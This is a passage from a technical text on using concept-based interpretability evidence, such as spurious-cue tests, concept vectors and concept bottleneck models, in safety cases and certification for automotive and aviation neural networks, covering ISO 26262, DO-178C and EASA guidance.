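If a network depends on a spurious cue, it should fail most often where the cue points to the wrong answer. Delzer and Bender created such conditions in small image collections. In the versions shown below, the cue agreed with the correct class in 98% of 1,000 images, of which they used 800 for training and 200 for validation. They then tested the networks on new images and calculated the accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of class and cue:

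| Task | Spurious cue | Validation accuracy | Average over the four groups, new images | Worst group, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | brightness of the background | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Smiling or not | opacity of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Cancer in tissue samples | colour cast from the hospital | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Blond hair or not | gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |

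The networks did well in validation because the validation images contained the same cue. On new images, the first three averaged little better than guessing. The hair classifier relied less on its cue, although the cue was equally common in its training data. Delzer and Bender suggest that this cue, gender, is a less convenient shortcut because it is harder to recognise than a watermark. So a correlation in the training data is a reason to test for dependence, but it doesn't show how strongly a network depends on the correlated cue.

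Another check is to reduce the network's reliance on the suspected cue. If the explanation is true, this should mainly fix the failures it predicted. For the small squares, removing the background's concept vector from the activations and retraining the later layers raised the worst group's accuracy from 1.8% to 37.3%. Penalising sensitivity along the vector during retraining instead gave 53.6%, and adding images in which only the cue had changed gave 88.3%. These improvements support the explanation, but the penalised network was still wrong on almost half of the worst group, so an assessor should not accept the penalty as proof that the network has stopped using the cue.

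The researchers had chosen the cues themselves, but they also tried to find them by grouping similar attribution maps, a method called spectral relevance analysis. This gave usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions. For smiling, the method placed 30 unsmiling faces in the "bold watermark" group, but only six belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew most of the groups by hand, with the advantage of knowing what they were looking for. In the cancer images, a black bar on some pictures made it harder to detect the colour cast with this method. The study used no road or runway images, where an unknown cue could be even harder to find.

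The study also shows why the test set needs enough unusual cases. In the versions shown in the table, each rare group had only two validation images, so its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that fails on half of such images has a one-in-four chance of getting both right. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, an assessor needs about 60 independent images without a failure, and consecutive frames of one pedestrian are not independent.

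Engineers should write down which cases they expect to fail more often, and by how much, before they look at the new images. Otherwise, they can almost always find some concept that fits the failures afterwards.

### An invented example: stripes under a pedestrian

Suppose developers claim that their detector gives higher scores to people on zebra crossings, and so misses more people elsewhere. The numbers below are invented.

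The first vector for "zebra crossing" is 93% accurate on held-out images. But it also falsely detects a crossing beneath 35% of people on roads without one, because most crossings in its training images had people on them. The developers collect new images in four equal groups, showing people, a crossing, both or neither. A vector trained on these images is only 88% accurate overall but at least 85% accurate in every group. The stripes fill 10% of the picture and receive 71% of the positive contributions, so the measurement is now good enough for the developers to continue.

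The developers then redraw both sets of images 20 times and get TCAV scores from 0.79 to 0.87, so the result does not depend on one particular sample. Using country roads instead of city streets as the comparison images gives a score of 0.80.

The tests of use give these results:

| Change | Result | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Paint out the stripes under 200 detected people | 22 people missed | 4 missed after repainting plain asphalt beside them |
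| Paint stripes under 100 missed people on plain roads | 31 people found | 6 found after repainting the asphalt under them |
| Reduce "zebra crossing" in the activations | average pedestrian score falls by 0.12 | largest fall among 99 control vectors: 0.03 |

The output depends on the stripes. Allowing for the control, painting them out causes 18 extra misses among 200 people, or 9%. The developers therefore predict that the miss rate in a new city will be about 9 percentage points higher away from crossings. They collect 400 people on crossings and 400 on plain roads, with similar distances, light and visibility. The detector misses 12 people on crossings (3%) and 38 on plain roads (9.5%). The difference of 6.5 points is smaller than predicted but too large to attribute to chance.

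The developers now have a good reason to add training images of people away from crossings. But the explanation would make a poor runtime monitor, because most roads have no crossing. An alarm triggered by missing stripes would sound almost all the time, usually with nobody in front of the car.

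## Using the evidence in certification and safety cases

Tests like those on the zebra crossing produce concept vectors, edited images and miss rates. An assessor needs to know which claim each result supports, and what would remain unproven even if every result were correct. Developers explain this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

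### Linking a claim to its evidence

Many safety cases use goal structuring notation, which draws the argument as a tree. The top of the tree is a goal, a claim that is either true or false. A strategy explains how the developers split this goal into smaller ones. Each branch should end in a solution, which is a piece of evidence such as a test report. Other boxes hold the context in which a goal applies and the developers' unproven assumptions. A diamond marks a branch that nobody has developed yet.

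Here is a branch for the claim that a detector recognises pedestrians by their bodies:

| Element | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The detector recognises pedestrians by their bodies | the four sub-goals |
| Context | City streets, up to 50 km/h, day and dusk; "pedestrian" includes wheelchair users | operational design domain |
| Strategy | Argue over what the network represents, what its output depends on and where it fails | |
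| Sub-goal 1 | The network represents head, torso, arms and legs | accuracy of each concept vector, with and without a crossing in the picture |
| Sub-goal 2 | Its output depends on them | covering body parts loses more detections than covering equal areas elsewhere |
| Sub-goal 3 | Its output does not depend on crossings or parked cars | painting them out loses no more detections than repainting plain asphalt |
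| Sub-goal 4 | It misses people no more often where these cues are absent | miss rates on new images, by group |
| Assumptions | The list of cues is complete; the edits do not disturb the network in other ways; the car runs the same network that the engineers tested | |

The hypothetical detector from the crossing example fails sub-goals 3 and 4, because it relied on the stripes and missed more people on plain roads. Its developers can't make the claim until they retrain the network and repeat the tests. If the new version passes, the weakest part of the branch will be the assumption that the list of cues is complete, because nobody can test a cue they haven't thought of.

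A complete branch of semantic evidence wouldn't show that the detector finds enough pedestrians. A network could rely entirely on bodies and still miss a third of pedestrians in heavy rain. The safety case therefore needs another branch covering miss rates by distance and light, the accuracy of the bounding boxes and the car's braking performance. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the developers need about 3,000 independent pedestrians without a miss. The semantic evidence helps them decide how to sample these pedestrians. If surroundings affect the detector, people on plain roads need a separate sample, since many easy cases on crossings would hide the misses there.

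### A template for ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in cars, requires a safety case but does not address faults specific to neural networks. *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020), written at the car supplier Continental, proposes a template for the part of the safety case that would cover these faults.

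The top goal of the safety case is that the system is acceptably safe to operate. To support it, developers argue that they followed the standard, that the probability of systematic faults in the network is low, and that the system prevents, detects or mitigates the faults that remain. To show that the fault probability is low, they argue that the network performs safely on a representative test set, is robust against small changes in the input, and uses the correct concepts and relations. Concept analysis, extracted rules and formal verification support the last of these claims. Schwalbe and Schels argue that developers need such evidence about the network's internal structure because the range of possible inputs is too complex for tests alone.

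They also propose two ways to improve a network. Concept enforcement retrains the network until it represents the concepts experts consider necessary. Modularisation splits it at layers whose outputs people can interpret, so engineers can check the smaller parts separately.

The experiment covers only a small part of this tree. It tested how well digits could be located inside a classifier that recognized 15 kinds of traffic sign with 98.2% accuracy. For the digit 3, the best training method located the concept with an average intersection over union of 0.47. The same method reached only 0.09 when the concept vector's weights were not first trained to distinguish image sections with the digit from those without it. This shows that engineers can find a digit in a small network if they choose the training method carefully.

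The rest of the concept branch is an assumption. Schwalbe and Schels did not enforce a concept, split a network or verify a rule in this experiment, and they left pedestrian detection to future work. Their evidence also falls short of the goal it supports, that the network *uses* essential concepts, because finding the digit 3 in a layer doesn't show that the speed-limit output depends on it. The template also doesn't specify how much evidence makes a fault probability "low".

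### The Fraunhofer safety case for roadwork signs

*Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) connects more of the tree to measurements. Its example is a car that hands control back to the driver when it recognises a roadwork sign, so missing a sign is the dangerous error. The classifier is a concept bottleneck model, which must predict named concepts before it predicts the sign.

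One paper describes the 43 signs in a German data set with 43 concepts, such as "white", "triangular" and "construction-site symbol". This adds four more specific requirements to the safety requirement "roadwork signs shall be detected". On images of roadwork signs, the model must recognise the white background, the red border, the triangle and the symbol often enough, though the paper leaves the required rates open. To prevent leakage, the model rounds every concept score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head.

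The bottleneck model was less accurate than an ordinary network with the same image-processing layers. Over 50 training runs each, it misclassified 2.66% of the test images on average, and the ordinary network misclassified 0.94%. In the best runs, the error rates were 1.85% and 0.45%. Costa de Araujo and colleagues see room for improvement in these runs, where the gap was smaller in percentage points. However, the bottleneck's error rate there was about four times the ordinary network's, compared with about three times for the averages.

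Their main evidence that the concepts explain the output is a count of 12,630 test images:

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sign right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Sign wrong | 0 | 285 |

The zero follows almost automatically from the design, because each type of sign has its own fixed list of concepts and the head only had to learn which of 43 lists belongs to which sign. The count demonstrates the link from concepts to output. It doesn't show that the model recognised "triangular" from the sign's shape, because the concept labels came from the type of sign and not from each picture. "Construction-site symbol" appears only on roadwork signs, which makes it another name for the class, so requiring the model to recognise the symbol adds little to requiring it to recognise the sign. Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that correlated concepts threaten their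 argument and that the part of the model that predicts the concepts remains a black box.

The safety case also relies on rules for spotting errors in operation. Every prediction must contain exactly one main colour and one shape, at most one border colour, and at most three numbers and three symbols. The rules catch the error on a partly hidden, shadowed priority sign, where the model detected no concepts. But they would not have caught the best model's only missed roadwork sign. The model detected the sign's white background, red border and triangle but not its symbol, and classified it as a yield sign, which is consistent with those concepts. The paper doesn't report what share of all errors the rules catch, so the claim that they mitigate remaining faults is still an assumption.

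The severity measure, which counts wrong concepts, also does not reflect how dangerous an error is. The missed roadwork sign scores only 1, although the system is meant to prevent exactly that error, while a blurred ice warning that the model classified as "keep right" scores 7. The measure is useful for finding bad images, but an assessor should rank failures by what the car would do next.

### Why DO-178C does not cover learned components

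Aircraft software usually has to follow DO-178C, which requires developers to break each requirement down until it describes individual pieces of code. They must then show that every piece traces back to a requirement and that the tests have exercised it. They must explain or remove any line of code that serves no requirement.

A neural network breaks this chain because its behaviour depends on its weights, and no requirement specifies what each weight should be. Its code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and processing a single runway image may execute nearly all of it. Replacing the trained weights with random ones would leave the code coverage unchanged, although the network could no longer find a runway. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) attributes the shortcomings of DO-178 and related standards to the shift from requirements-driven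 to data-driven development. DO-178 still suits the program that runs the trained network.

The US Federal Aviation Administration has studied a more general basis for approval, the Overarching Properties, using a runway alignment system as its example. Of the three properties, *intent* means that the defined behaviour is what people want, *correctness* that the system behaves as defined under foreseeable conditions, and *innocuity* that anything in it beyond the defined behaviour does no unacceptable harm. None of them refers to explanation, but semantic evidence could support all three. For a network that keeps an aircraft on the centreline, developers could express intent in concepts such as "centreline" and "crossing runway", and support correctness with tests for each concept. Innocuity is the hardest to support, because the network may have learned behaviour that nobody specified, such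 as a response to the aircraft's shadow. Switching off the shadow in a simulator tests for that response, but it can't show that there are no others.

### What EASA asks of developers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its framework for machine learning in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, published in March 2024. EASA first asks developers for learning assurance, which is evidence that they have controlled the data, training and testing well enough for the network's performance to be trusted. EASA considers explanation impractical without this evidence.

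One anticipated means of compliance is to evaluate performance over all pairs of parameters in the operational design domain. Eight parameters with four values each form 28 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so there are 448 combinations to cover, compared with 65,536 for all eight parameters together. The check would expose a test set with no images of dry roads at dusk. It could still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as dusk, a wet surface and worn paint.

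EASA accepts that learning assurance may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough, so it adds objectives for explainability. One group of these objectives is meant for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. The applicant has to identify who needs explanations, describe what they need and document the methods for providing it. At a minimum, the explanations should help strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect remaining bias and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviour. A test for zebra-crossing stripes would serve all of these purposes.

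EASA leaves the choice of method open. It refers to Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II*, a report on neural networks in aviation, for examples such as saliency maps and images that activate a filter most strongly, and calls this material illustrative. Concept vectors aren't among the listed examples, but nothing excludes them. But none of the objectives in this group sets a test of faithfulness, so an applicant could satisfy the wording by documenting a saliency method that shows a convincing patch around the runway, without learning what the network relies on. Assessors would have to ask for controls and predictions themselves.

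The same group of objectives requires a measure of confidence in the output, and monitoring of the inputs, outputs and confidence. It also requires a recording from which investigators can reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. Investigators who have the original images and the exact version of the network can recompute its internal activations, so the recording need not include them. They can then test any concept, including ones that nobody had considered before the accident. But storing ten uncompressed images a second, at the size TaxiNet uses, takes about 8 gigabytes an hour, and compression could remove the details that caused the error.

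Applicants also need to renew explanations when a system changes. If an applicant wants to use an approved network at another airport, the objective on explanation methods applies again. An applicant who retrains an existing network, such as the pretrained encoder in the vision-based landing study, may take credit for what is already known about that network but has to add explanations for the new version.

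### What pilots need to know

EASA treats explanations for pilots and other users separately, under human factors. These have to be clear, relevant to the task, timely and valid, at a suitable level of detail. How much a pilot needs depends on the division of work:

| Role of the AI | Example from EASA | Explanation for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Augments what the pilot sees | better display of nearby traffic | nothing beyond existing rules for cockpit design |
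| Helps the pilot decide | suggests where to divert | enough to judge the suggestion |
| Works with the pilot | configures the aircraft for the approach | feedback on its decisions and actions |
| Acts alone, but a person can override it | one person on the ground manages several drones | enough to decide when to override |
| Acts alone, with no user | fully autonomous flight | none |

Developers still have to provide explanations in the case covered by the last row, because EASA expects engineers and investigators to need them at every level of autonomy, with the amount depending mainly on how critical the system is.

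Engineers and pilots need different explanations from a runway detector. An engineer may want to know that the concept "threshold stripes" was weak in the network's last layer. At 140 knots, a pilot 280 metres from the runway threshold reaches it in about four seconds, which leaves no time to interpret concept scores. The warning "Runway position unreliable" would be more useful to the pilot, provided it is correct. EASA also notes that a message about a malfunction won't increase a pilot's trust in the system, which is appropriate because the pilot should trust it less at that moment.

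### Rules and standards in late 2026

As of September, EASA's guidance had not yet become law (EASA, 2026). EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on 3 June and accepted comments until 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to advanced automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and is the last one planned under the current roadmap.

EASA began the legal route on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it says proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, lists explainability as an element of the framework and quotes EASA's plan for a second proposal to link the framework to existing aviation rules. EASA's September summary lists no second proposal.

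| Document | Status in October 2026 | Position on explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | published standard | silent on neural networks; a safety case may include it |
| ISO 21448 | published in 2022 | permits it as evidence that wrong outputs won't lead to hazardous behaviour |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | published in December 2024 | permits it in the required argument that an AI component meets its safety requirements |
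| DO-178C | in use for conventional software | silent |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | guidance | asks for it, but leaves the method to the applicant |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 03 | proposal, consultation closed | builds on Issue 02 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | proposal, not yet binding | includes explainability in the proposed framework |

The entries for the two newer ISO documents are based on the kind of argument each document requires, according to Costa de Araujo and colleagues. Neither argument has to rely on evidence from inside the network, so developers could also try to support it with test results and safeguards.

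A joint SAE and EUROCAE working group has been developing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. When EASA drafted Issue 02, it expected the group's progress to help complete its own means of compliance, but its September 2026 summary doesn't mention the standard. An applicant should therefore agree with EASA in advance how far following ARP6983 would count towards the explainability objectives.

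### Whether approval should require interpretability

Supporters of requiring explanations can point out that a network may pass its tests by responding to zebra crossings instead of people. Performance tests can reveal such a fault only if testers include the right images, which they can identify from an explanation. Explanations also help after an accident. Once Fremont and colleagues knew that a crossing runway caused errors in TaxiNet, an operator could have looked for other airports with the same layout instead of waiting for the next failure.

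Opponents can answer that the methods are too unreliable to decide an approval, because the results can change with the example images and an applicant could run many analyses and submit only the most reassuring one. Requiring explanations could also favour less accurate networks. At the average error rates in the Fraunhofer study, the interpretable model would misread 2,660 of 100,000 signs and the ordinary network 940. The ordinary network is better for a driver approaching roadworks, even if nobody can explain it. Regulators also license pilots based on training and tests, without examining how their brains recognise a runway.

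The alternative is to test performance, add redundant systems and monitor them in operation. Testing alone can't show that a system meets aviation's limit for the worst failures, which is usually less than one per billion flight hours. That would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Redundancy makes the target look achievable, because if three systems each fail once in 1,000 hours and fail independently, all three fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours.

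But that calculation assumes the three systems fail independently. If 1% of one system's failures have a cause that also disables the other two, such as an unusual runway marking, the combined failure rate rises to one in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times worse. Three networks trained on similar images could easily share such a weakness. Monitors don't remove the problem, since the best one in the runway study by Dario and colleagues caught only a fifth of the detector's errors. A radar or satellite-based position is a better backup than another camera network because it doesn't depend on what the runway looks like.

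The strongest reason to demand semantic evidence is that average accuracy can't support some of the claims made in safety cases. An applicant who claims that two networks fail for different reasons, or that a detector ignores its surroundings, should have to support that claim with tested explanations. This doesn't justify requiring every network to be interpretable. If an independent system checks each of a network's outputs and the aircraft can safely do without them, performance tests may be enough. EASA takes a similar view of AI tools used by approved aviation organisations, which may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies what they produce.
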